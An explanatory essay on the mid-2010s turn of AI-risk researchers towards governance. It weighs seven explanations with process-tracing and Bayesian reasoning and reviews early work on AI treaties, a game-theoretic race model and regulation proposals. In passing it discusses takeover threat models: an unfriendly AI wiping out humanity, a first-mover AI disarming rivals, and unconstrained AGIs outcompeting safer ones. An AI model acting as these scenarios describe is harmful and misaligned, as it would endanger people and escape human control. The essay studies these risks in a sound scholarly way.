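# When and why did people worried about AI risk turn to governance? The evidence and its limits

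## What changed in the mid-2010s, and how is it explained?

In the mid-2010s, people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe began to work more on governments, companies and the competition between them. Earlier work had centred on how to design a very capable machine that would not harm its builders or anyone else. By 2018 the University of Oxford had a research programme on the politics of AI, and one of the field's largest funders was backing the institute that hosted it. The governance turn, or the turn, is this growth of governance work among people worried about catastrophic AI risk, some time between about 2013 and 2018. Its date, size and causes are all in question.

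Governance here has the sense used in Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which covers laws, norms, policies, politics and institutions, including non-governmental ones. Both a treaty and a laboratory's rule about which models to publish count as governance. An older label, AI strategy, covers the broader question of how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI, including forecasts of when it will come.

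Four organisations recur in this history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its tax filings listed its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a multidisciplinary group at Oxford, in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started in 2014 and ran the first large round of AI safety grants in 2015. Open Philanthropy, an American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made AI risk a focus area in 2016.

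The field was tiny in 2013. Notes from a September conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman (Open Philanthropy, 2013) list groups that explicitly worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. They included FHI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and a centre in Cambridge with a board of directors and one employee.

### The small-team scenario

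Much early thinking rested on the small-team scenario, in which a small group with the right ideas could build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Steven Byrnes, summarising the view years later in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. He calls this "brain in a box in a basement". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and the view's best-known advocate, reckoned in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a well-designed mind could get by with a small pool of programmers as teachers and, later, a huge pool of electronic data.

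In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky explained why this left institutions so little to do. He sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one small group defects, and he thought such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing body, such as a legislature or the United Nations, and can take decades of movement-building with no promise of success. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to pass a threshold. A hundred million dollars is hard to raise, he wrote, but "vastly easier" to get than a global political change.

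The argument needed a first-mover effect as well as the point about cost. That effect depends on two assumptions about the first AI to cross some critical threshold, such as the point where each self-improvement leads, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement (1.0006 rather than 0.9994 in his example).

- If that AI is unfriendly, it can wipe out the human species.
- If it is Friendly, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that reliably benefits people, it can stop a hostile AI from arising or find some other way to protect humanity.

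If both claims are true, somebody has to get the design right once, in one place, before anyone else builds to a lower standard. Even if ninety-nine laboratories obeyed a law, it would not protect anyone from the hundredth. Yudkowsky thought that whether a lone defector could do that much damage was a natural fact about possible AIs, which no human decision could change.

Yudkowsky's small-team scenario included a condition, written down in advance, under which institutions would start to matter. If the first powerful AI could not do catastrophic damage alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs could hold off the rest, legislation might require researchers to report how they planned to keep their systems Friendly, or penalise those whose systems did harm. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not and chose to prepare for them. He expected that it would still be possible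 to switch to this majoritarian strategy if the jumps did not occur.

Yudkowsky saw growing computing power as a danger because it would let less brilliant people build AGI. His argument looks odd today because it left out the possibility that AGI might one day take so much computing power that only a few very rich organisations could try to build it.

Not everyone in these circles accepted the scenario. The economist Robin Hanson argued at length with Yudkowsky over whether one project could suddenly outrun the rest of the economy, and MIRI published their exchange, with contributions from colleagues, as a book in 2013. In October of that year Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, met three sceptical visitors: Holden Karnofsky, later a head of Open Philanthropy, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI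 strategy* (2014), records two different views of the future. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He allowed that the safe AI did not have to come out of "MIRI's basement", but said it would have to come from a project far more worried about safety than any he could see. Amodei remarked, while setting up a technical question, that the first machine to match human vision would probably be Google's.

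### A short chronology

- **July 2014.** Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book mainly about controlling machines much cleverer than people, with some discussion of races between the projects that build them. It became a bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it.
- **January 2015.** FLI brought AI researchers and people worried about AI risk together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Its grant round followed, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy.
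- **December 2015.** Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, a laboratory that set out to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity.
- **March 2016.** AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. It relied on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.
- **2017–18.** The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI and set up its Governance of AI Program, which published a research agenda in 2018.

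The first four events happened within twenty months. If governance work took off in the second half of 2016, that was after all four, so the order of events cannot show which one mattered.

The dates themselves are also sometimes uncertain by a year, which matters when the possible causes are months apart. Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, traces the Oxford programme to a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center that opened in 2015. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history that he calls neither unbiased nor complete, dates the same centre's start to 2016. He also puts the Puerto Rico conference in 2015 in his main text but in January 2016 in a photograph's caption. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates MIRI's change of name to 2013, while Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in their scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic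 Discipline*, date it to 2012.

### Four things "the turn" can mean

In the plainest sense, a turn to governance means that governance work grew in absolute terms, with more people, papers, grants and meetings. This is a weak claim because every part of a field can grow at once, and it would be surprising if it were false.

A stronger claim is that governance took a larger share of all work on AI risk. Governance work can grow while its share falls. If, to use invented numbers, ten people worked on AI risk in 2013, two of them on governance, and forty did so in 2017, six of them on governance, then governance work tripled while its share fell from 20 to 15 per cent. Technical work was in fact expanding in this period. The *Timeline of AI safety* records a shift of effort towards a technical agenda in 2014, the year of Bostrom's book. MIRI had made a similar shift at the start of 2013, when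 Muehlhauser moved its focus from strategy to technical research. He told Karnofsky that nobody else would do the technical work, that it drew stronger researchers and more academic interest, that some strategic insights would only come from trying to build the systems, and that FHI and other groups were by then doing the strategy work. Governance's share could therefore have risen years after the absolute amount of governance work did, or not at all.

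"The turn" can also refer to new ideas in the literature, which may appear well before funding does. FHI researchers' formal model of an AI race, in which a winner-takes-all prize pushes developers to rush, appeared in a journal in 2016, before Oxford had a governance programme. Earlier texts push the date back further, depending on how much political detail an idea needs to count as new.

Finally, individuals may have changed their minds. Most accounts of the turn seem to mean this, and it is the hardest to observe. A group's average view can shift because its membership changes, which statisticians call a composition effect. When Dafoe arrived at FHI in 2017, the average researcher there became more interested in international politics without anyone changing an opinion. Individual careers can also mislead. Muehlhauser already thought strategy was important in 2013, when he defended MIRI's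 technical focus and was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence* so that MIRI's mathematicians would think about strategy. The fact that he was describing Open Philanthropy's governance grants around the end of 2020 is therefore weak evidence that he changed his mind.

The same history could therefore include ideas from the 2000s, changed minds in 2014, a jump in paid posts in 2017 and no lasting change in share. The question of when the turn happened could have four correct answers, depending on which of these it refers to.

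### Seven explanations

Some of the following explanations come from participants and historians. Others are the obvious alternatives that any account has to deal with.

1. People came to expect AGI from large companies with a great deal of compute. Burden and colleagues reproduce estimates in which the compute behind leading AI systems doubled about every two years until 2010, and then every 5.7 months until around 2015. A basement team cannot keep up with that, while a company that can has investors, rivals and a government to deal with, which gives governance something to act on. By 2018 the description of a talk by Jade Leung of the Oxford programme, which Creighton quotes, called private firms "the only prominent actors that have expressed ambitions to develop AGI".

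2. New money arrived. Sandberg recalls that FHI's staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics in the early years just to pay the bills, and that funding rose substantially after *Superintelligence*. On this account people already wanted to study governance, and donors made it possible.

3. *Superintelligence* brought attention. The book carried arguments from specialist papers and online forums to a wide public, including rich and well-connected readers. Burden and colleagues suggest that the publicity may have contributed to the later surge in research and funding, and governance would have grown as part of that surge.

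4. Progress in deep learning became visible, and with it came the fear of a race. From 2012 neural networks improved quickly at recognising images, then at Atari games, then at Go, so that powerful AI seemed nearer and its likely form clearer. Sandberg writes that questions about governing its arrival became more pressing as a result. Rapid progress also gave companies and states a reason to hurry, and hurrying developers may skimp on safety whether or not a technical solution exists.

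5. Newcomers brought skills in social science and policy. At a 2017 conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", since AI would transform international politics. A political scientist can be expected to ask political questions. If enough of them join, the field's output changes even where its founders think exactly what they thought before.

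6. Governments became interested for reasons of their own. The Obama administration was studying AI in 2016. A year later the United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for it, and a German ethics commission issued guidelines for automated vehicles. Advice on policy is worth more when officials are asking for it, so people who had always cared about governance may simply have seen better odds.

7. There was no turn, only steady growth of older work. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard drafted an enforceable regulation for safe AI at the Singularity Institute's own request, as he recounts in his *SIAI critique*. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, was still complaining that the institute "discounts pre-singularity politics". A series of posts from the early 2010s, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, treated the forming of a Friendly AI team as one option among several,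 next to raising awareness of safety concerns and influencing the order in which technologies arrive. What looks like a turn would then be the moment when a small body of work grew big enough for outsiders to notice.

Several of these explanations can be true together. Progress in deep learning could have led companies to spend more on compute, donors and officials could have noticed the spending and the headlines, and the donors could then have paid political scientists' salaries. If so, most of the explanations are correct, and people who disagree about the main cause are disagreeing about which step would have been hardest to replace.

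The explanations also fit different meanings of the turn. Extra money can easily explain an increase in governance work, but it explains a larger share for governance only if donors favoured it over technical research, or if technical research had less room to grow. An influx of social scientists can raise the share without anyone changing their mind. A new expectation about who will build AGI might change people's minds, since it removes a premise of the small-team scenario. All three explanations are compatible, up to a point, with the view that governance work grew steadily. New donors can fund the continuation of an old trend, and defenders of steady growth need only deny that the trend changed.

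## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

Political scientists use process tracing to test explanations of a single event that several causes might have produced. They look for the traces that each cause should have left. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, likens this to detective work. The researcher lists the suspects, works out who should have told what to whom, and when, if each were guilty, and then searches the records.

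Evidence can tell the explanations apart only if it is more likely under some than under others. All seven explanations of the turn allow for an increase in the number of people working on AI policy at Oxford between 2013 and 2017, so that increase favours none of them. Some of the reasons people gave don't help either. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky justified Open Philanthropy's plan to make AI risk a major priority by the problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability. Open Philanthropy judged every cause by those three criteria, so he would probably have written much the same whether compute, a book or a conversation with a friend had persuaded him.

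### Four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four ways evidence can test an explanation. The tests differ in whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it.

A *straw-in-the-wind* test can neither confirm an explanation nor rule it out. In July 2015 FHI and its partners in Cambridge won a grant from FLI. Bostrom commented, in the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, that the money would "enable Oxford to expand its research in this area". This fits the money explanation. But grant recipients thank their donors, and he could have made the same comment if he had wanted to expand for another reason and the grant had merely been convenient.

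An explanation must pass a *hoop* test to stay in contention, but passing adds little support for it. Time order is the obvious example, since a cause cannot come after its effect. In the application for that grant, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the applicants promised policies for governments and industry leaders to enact. They wrote it months before AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, so that victory cannot have started Oxford's policy work. The broader explanation, that progress in deep learning prompted the turn to governance, still passes the test because rapid progress had begun years earlier.

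The result also depends on what counts as the start. Creighton traces the Oxford programme to the centre that this grant paid for. GovAI, the think tank that grew out of the programme, dates its founding to Yale University in 2016. If the 2016 date is used, AlphaGo may have come first, in which case even the narrow version of the explanation passes the hoop test.

*Smoking-gun* evidence strongly supports an explanation when it is found, but its absence weakens the explanation only slightly. For the money explanation, an imaginary example is an FHI plan from 2013 for a policy team, marked as unaffordable, which the institute carried out almost unchanged after July 2015. Finding such a plan would be surprising if money had not been the obstacle. Failing to find one would mean much less, because small institutes do not always write down plans that they cannot pay for. A definition in *Qualitative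 & Multi-Method Research* (2014) includes the warning that smoking-gun evidence does not exclude other explanations. Here, the plan would not explain why the people who wrote it wanted a policy team.

A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Evaluators rarely have the evidence for one, according to the website BetterEvaluation. *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* (Jacobs, 2013) describes a design that comes close. The design compares people within one case whose experiences and material interests pointed in different directions. Jacobs's example is Bennett's study of Soviet and Russian military interventions. The army as an organisation stood to gain from more interventions, but veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the fiercest opponents in uniform of the war in Chechnya, as their experience would predict and the army's interest would not.

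A similar test of the turn would need some researchers who received new money but did not follow companies' compute, and others who followed it closely but received no new money. If only the second group moved into governance, that would support the compute explanation and count against the money explanation. These two groups may never have existed, because the field was small and people read the same forums and applied to the same donors.

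### The memo and the recollection

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think the four labels unnecessary. Evidence favours one explanation over another to some degree, and they would rather estimate the degree. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does this in one line:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

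The prior odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of another before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a historian gives the compute explanation a 20 per cent chance and the money explanation an 80 per cent chance, so the prior odds on compute are 0.25. The historian looks for a 2015 memo in which an organisation names compute as its reason for hiring policy staff. If compute was the reason, there is a 30 per cent chance that such a memo exists, since most organisations do not record their reasons so clearly. If money was the reason, the chance is 3 per cent, because somebody might have cited compute to justify a post they wanted anyway.

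| What happens | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Chance of the compute explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The historian finds the memo | 0.3 ÷ 0.03 = 10 | 2.5 | 71% |
| A full search finds no memo | 0.7 ÷ 0.97 = 0.72 | 0.18 | 15% |
| A participant recalls, years later, that compute was the reason | 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 | 0.4 | 29% |

If the compute explanation is right, the recollection is more likely to turn up than the memo, with a probability of 0.8, but it is much weaker evidence. A participant who moved because a grant came through might also remember compute as the reason, especially if compute had since come to seem the obvious one. Fairfield and Charman therefore advise recording testimony as "source S stated X" instead of treating X itself as the evidence. Here, the evidence is that a particular person gave this reason in a particular year to a particular audience.

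The drop to 15 per cent after a failed search assumes that the search was complete. If the historian could look in only half of the places where a memo might be, finding nothing would lower the figure only to 18 per cent. Jacobs could draw conclusions from silence in his work on the German pension law of 1889 because he had fairly full transcripts from several settings. In those transcripts, officials never raised the danger that later governments would raid the pension fund, although some of them would have gained from making the argument. AI-risk organisations in 2015 did not keep comparable records, so a topic's absence from their public blog posts is weak evidence that it went unmentioned in their meetings.

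The starting figure matters too. After reading the same memo, a historian who starts at 50 per cent moves to 91, while one who starts at 5 per cent reaches only 34. Fairfield and Charman suggest several ways round this, such as starting with equal probabilities or reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own priors. They admit that assigning numbers to such evidence is partly arbitrary, but the numbers help two people who disagree find out where they differ. One may doubt the 20 per cent, while the other thinks 0.03 is far too low because everybody in 2015 was talking about compute.

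They measure evidence in decibels, with every 10 decibels multiplying the odds by ten. They also suggest a high standard for decisive evidence, about 30 decibels, which is a likelihood ratio of a thousand. The imaginary memo provides 10 decibels and the recollection 2. Several such memos, from organisations that had not conferred, could add up to a strong case.

As Bennett points out, evidence that fits an explanation can still count against it if it fits a rival better. Suppose an institute advertised a policy job a week after receiving a grant, and that this had a probability of 0.4 under the compute explanation and 0.8 under the money explanation. The advert would be consistent with the compute explanation, but it would lower the chance that this explanation is right from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

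### When two causes work together

The comparison so far has assumed, as a simplification, that either compute or money was responsible, but not both. *2019 Addendum* (Collier 2019) credits the political scientist Zaks with a fuller account of how explanations can relate, in which they need not be mutually exclusive. Bennett handles this by listing each combination as a separate hypothesis, which here would be compute alone, money alone, both, or neither.

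In the invented example, the historian could split the 20 per cent into 10 for compute alone and 10 for compute and money together, leaving 80 for money alone. The memo is about equally likely under the first two explanations, so finding it raises their total to 71 per cent but leaves them even, at about 36 per cent each. The memo shows that compute probably mattered, but not whether it would have been enough without the money. The historian would need something like an earlier plan, also based on compute, that had stalled until a donor appeared.

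Six possible causes, each either at work or not, give 64 combinations, including the one in which none was at work and the older strand of governance work kept growing. Estimating 64 sets of probabilities for every document would be impractical. Bennett recommends calculating probabilities only for a few strong pieces of evidence and reasoning about the rest in words, as do Fairfield and Charman.

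### What each explanation predicts

The expectations below describe what we would tend to see if each explanation were true. Events could depart from any one of them without refuting the explanation.

| Explanation | Order of events | Who moves first | Reasons written down at the time | Old members or new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with large compute will build AGI | Companies' spending rises, then governance plans appear, perhaps before any grant | Groups that forecast AI progress or know the large laboratories well | Cost of compute; the small number of companies able to pay it | Old members switch, above all those who had accepted the small-team scenario |
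| New money | Grants come before hiring; older plans wait for them | Institutes with plans but no funds | Budgets, vacancies, the donor's own categories | Old members do what they already wanted to do, and hire others |
| *Superintelligence* | Growth follows the book, or the drafts that insiders read | New organisations and outsiders | The book's arguments and vocabulary | Mostly new arrivals who cite the book |
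| Deep learning and fear of a race | Bursts of activity follow striking results | Groups in touch with AI researchers | Shorter forecasts; rivalry between companies or states | Old members switch and new ones arrive |
| Newcomers from social science and policy | People arrive first and topics change afterwards | Organisations that hire them | Concepts from the study of war, treaties and institutions | New ones arrive; old members think what they thought before |
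| Governments' own interest | Official inquiries come before the community's policy work | Groups with contacts among officials | Requests for advice; openings to influence a decision | Old members change activities without changing their minds |
| Steady growth, no turn | No change of pace at any date | Groups already working on strategy | The same reasons as before 2013 | Gradual growth in both |

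The last column best isolates the newcomers' effect. Jacobs recommends looking for "carriers", people whose ideas are known from before they joined an institution, and checking whether its decisions changed after they came in. One of his examples is the arrival of Keynesian economists in the American and British governments. Dafoe may be a carrier. The 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* introduces him as a scholar of the causes of world peace and stability, an interest he is unlikely to have picked up from MIRI. We would still need to explain why somebody decided that a centre for AI needed a scholar of peace and funded his salary.

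Written reasons offer the best chance of telling the compute explanation apart from the fear of a race, since both can lead old members to switch at about the same time. Jacobs prefers private records to public ones, because colleagues trying to reach a decision have less need to make their motives look good. But even a private document may have readers its writer needs to persuade, as the 2015 grant application did. FLI's call for proposals had invited applications for centres "focusing on policy and forecasting", according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, so anyone who wanted money for such a centre had to explain why policy mattered.

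The call gives the money explanation some support, because a donor-funded programme explicitly requested policy work. It also makes the application weaker evidence of what the applicants would have done without the call, and it does not explain why FLI included policy.

### Causes that arrived together

The column on the order of events would be the easiest to check if the possible causes were spread over a decade, but they are crowded into 2014–16. Even the money explanation has more than one possible starting date. FLI issued its call for proposals in the first half of 2015 and awarded nearly $7 million in July. In December, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced just over $15 million from the Leverhulme foundation for a ten-year AI centre at Cambridge.

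A single announcement can contain several of the causes. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. It said this growth "follows" *Superintelligence*, which could mean that the book caused the growth or only that it came out earlier. Musk both admired the book and provided the money, so the explanations based on attention and funding both partly depend on him.

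More precise dates would help, but a cause can have effects before its official date. Some insiders read *Superintelligence* in draft, so it could have influenced them well before its publication in July 2014. Applicants for the FLI grants planned policy work before they had the money, because they hoped to get it. If we applied a hoop test mechanically, rejecting any cause officially dated after its apparent effect, we could reject a correct explanation.

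Jacobs gets more from the order of events by following one decision through its stages. In 1925 British ministers had to choose between building up a fund for future pensions and paying pensions out of each year's revenue. The second option was more attractive to voters, and many officials also distrusted politicians with a large fund, so either votes or ideas could explain why it was chosen. But the archives show that ministers, who had elections to win, first proposed the fund, and that a committee of civil servants, who did not, blocked it. That sequence is better explained by the officials' ideas than by votes. For the turn to governance, the equivalent would be to find the meeting at which an organisation decided to hire its first policy researcher, and to establish who argued for the hire and whether a grant was already expected.

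Donors also make it hard to separate conviction from incentive, because they choose whom to fund. A donor who cares about policy will fund a researcher who already cares about policy. The researcher's convictions and the terms of the grant would then lead to the same behaviour, so observing the researcher's work cannot show which is responsible. Jacobs describes the same difficulty in politics, where voters choose politicians who already share their goals, and the politicians' beliefs and incentives then favour the same actions.

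### One case and no control group

If Musk's money caused the turn, then, roughly, the turn would have been smaller, later or absent without it, but nobody can observe the mid-2010s without that money. Wang (2026) argues in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* that standard process tracing has no good answer to this problem. Records can establish that a grant arrived and that a researcher started work, but it is much less clear how they could establish that the grant caused the researcher to start.

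Wang discusses a proposal by the philosopher Runhardt to compare the case with similar ones in which the suspected cause was missing. Other catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, might serve for this comparison. Some of the people and donors who worried about AI also worried about pandemics, but there was no sudden rise in companies' compute in that field. If work on governing biological research grew just as fast once the donors arrived, money would look more important and compute less so. The comparison is loose because governments had been regulating dangerous pathogens for decades and had barely begun to regulate AI.

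Wang's own partial solution is to look at the details of the outcome, since different causes can produce the same general result but with different details. If expectations about compute drove the turn, early governance work should focus on the few companies that could afford to build AGI. If funding drove it, projects might match the headings of a donor's call and stop when the grant ran out. If political scientists drove it, we would expect them to write about treaties and great-power rivalry. Wang acknowledges that such inferences need extra assumptions. For example, a political scientist hired because of worries about compute might well go on writing about treaties.

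### Ten accounts that may count as one

domain-b's *Elon Musk funds Oxford, Cambridge research on safe and beneficial AI* (2015) appeared on a news site on 13 July 2015, twelve days after Oxford's announcement. Its opening sentence is the same as Oxford's, except that "£1m" is written "£1-million". Citing both as evidence that the grant was for "policy and technical research" would count a single source, Oxford's press office, twice.

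Copying is harder to spot in recollections. People in a small field hear one another's talks, read one another's posts and settle on a common story, sometimes without noticing. Using the invented numbers, if ten participants independently recalled that compute was the reason, and each recollection had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, together they would multiply the odds by about 110 and raise the probability of the compute explanation from 20 per cent to 96. If nine of them were repeating the first, it would rise only to 29. A real group would probably fall somewhere between, because some people would remember for themselves and others would fill gaps from what they had read.

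Fairfield and Charman add that whether two sources are independent depends on what an explanation implies about how both came to exist. Once one prominent account has named compute as the cause, a second account is likely to do the same even if money was the real cause, because its author may have absorbed the first. The second account's likelihood ratio then falls towards one, so it adds almost no evidence for compute over money.

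Bennett advises varying the kind of evidence, since each further item of the same kind is less likely to surprise us. After a few recollections, an old budget or job advert is more useful than another recollection, even if it is not very informative on its own. But documents of different kinds can still share an origin. Oxford's announcement and the grant application, for instance, both describe the centre in terms that its founders had good reason to supply.

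## What had been written about AI politics and strategy by the end of 2014?

Most of the main ideas about AI and politics appeared in writing well before 2015, as we would expect if there was no turn, only steady growth of older work. By the end of 2014, people in the AI-risk community had asked whether a treaty on AI could work, built a mathematical model of a race between developers, and put regulation on a short list of promising responses. Few of them proposed hiring anyone to work on policy. Over the same period MIRI, which had employed or published several of these writers, was cutting its own strategy research.

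### Could a treaty work?

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how far regulating AI research is comparable to stopping nuclear weapons from spreading. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines as capable as skilled people design their own successors, too fast for humans to supervise. Several writers had called for regulation to slow research and leave time for safety. Enthusiasts for the technology replied that regulation would fail because governments compete with one another, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation efforts.

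Two years later, Shulman gave a fuller answer in an extended abstract with Stuart Armstrong (Shulman and Armstrong 2011). They thought a small lead would matter far more with AI than with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and none of those gaps let the leader disarm the rest. During an intelligence explosion, a few months' lead might amount to many generations of technology, which could be enough to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely. A state that expected this would have strong reasons to hurry, and to take control of any system that might start the process.

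They also thought that AI could cause a catastrophe during development, before anyone chose to use it as a weapon. Everyone would share that risk, while most of the benefits would go to whoever finished first. More computing power, for example, would speed up a project but make it impossible for people to supervise the system in detail. The states most optimistic or careless about the danger would be the most likely to take the lead.

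All this gives states more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. But Shulman and Armstrong expected an AI treaty to be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for. AI research, they wrote, needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so checking compliance would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers. A country that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish. They still saw some hope, because if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could use that advantage to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

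This is an argument about governance, and it dates from 2011 at the latest. It also affects the explanation that people turned to governance because their expectations about compute changed. Shulman and Armstrong treated hardware as something that anybody might have, which gave them a reason to doubt that a treaty would work. If building AGI takes so much compute that only a few companies can pay for it, inspectors have far fewer places to visit. The idea of arms control for AI existed before expectations about compute changed, so the change cannot have produced it, but it could have made the idea look more practical.

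These early texts focused mainly on states. One commenter on the 2011 abstract asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved some thought, and suggested IBM. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay that draws on Shulman's paper, discusses private companies mainly as something governments might seize. It predicts that the American military would at some point confiscate a serious AI project from Google or Goldman Sachs, unless progress came too suddenly or the developers stayed hidden or moved to a country that would protect them.

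### A model of the race

In their abstract, Shulman and Armstrong promised a game-theoretic model of an AI arms race. The model appeared in October 2013 in *Racing to the Precipice*, an FHI technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

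A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. The remaining quantity, *μ*, sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When *μ* is small, a less skilled team can overtake a more skilled one by taking more risks.

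Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. In the easiest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
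- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

**s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en)**

This holds when *μ* is smaller than *en*. Above that, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

If each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks. If all the capabilities are public, the best team wins and its safety depends on how far ahead it is of the second. Armstrong and colleagues derived a formula for each case, and putting some numbers into the formulas gives these risks of disaster:

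| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (*μ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity usually increase the danger, and, surprisingly, so does more information. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real one in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. If they were right, visible progress could add to the danger by letting teams see where they stood. That would give some support to the explanation that deep learning and the fear of a race caused the turn to governance, although the model predates most of the events this explanation relies on.

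The percentages are only as reliable as the model's inputs, and nobody had measured enmity between AI developers. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it goes slowly enough. This sets aside the problem that MIRI was working on, but shows that solving it might not be sufficient, because a team that knows how to build a safe machine can still lose to an equally capable team that skips the precautions.

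Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects, agreeing on common aims, and steering research towards methods in which recklessness brings little advantage. They added that the model might help in planning and regulating AI. They did not say which nations or groups they had in mind, or who should approach them.

### Regulation on a short list

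In July 2013 MIRI released *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2013), a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger. It sorted them into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AGI safe from the inside. The actions by society ranged from doing nothing to giving up AGI research altogether, with regulation in between.

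In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), the journal version of their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy picked out the proposals they found most promising. For the medium term, these were regulation, merging with machines, confining AGIs, building AGIs that only answer questions, and deliberately giving AGIs weaknesses in their motivation. The list follows the order of the survey, so regulation's place at the top isn't evidence of how they ranked it. For the long term, they preferred two technical approaches, teaching machines human values and giving them human-like architectures. Regulation may therefore have appealed to them mostly as a way to gain time.

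They also thought people often forgot that making some AGIs safe is not enough. A complete proposal needs a way to ensure that most or nearly all AGIs are safe, or to stop the others from doing serious harm. Even if AGI arrived gradually, the outcome might be bad, because the systems least constrained by human values could outcompete the rest. A clever design cannot solve this unless its owner or some institution can impose it on everyone, as Yudkowsky hoped a Friendly AI would.

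Sotala and Yampolskiy reached this view without assuming that compute would be scarce. They cited estimates that put the human brain's computing capacity between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer in November 2012 managed about 10¹⁶, though the two measures are not directly comparable. Researchers lacked the software, and once somebody wrote it, cheap hardware might be able to run thousands or millions of AGIs. So people could take regulation seriously without believing that only rich companies could build AGI, though they might have needed that belief to spend their careers on regulation.

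### *Superintelligence* and its helpers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, brought much of this material together. Its main discussion of politics is in a chapter near the end on the strategic picture. Bostrom asks in what order powerful technologies should arrive, uses the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to explain why competitors might neglect safety, and argues that they should collaborate. He proposes a common good principle, that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He adds that a company could already adopt a mild version at almost no cost, by promising to share any profits above some enormous threshold.

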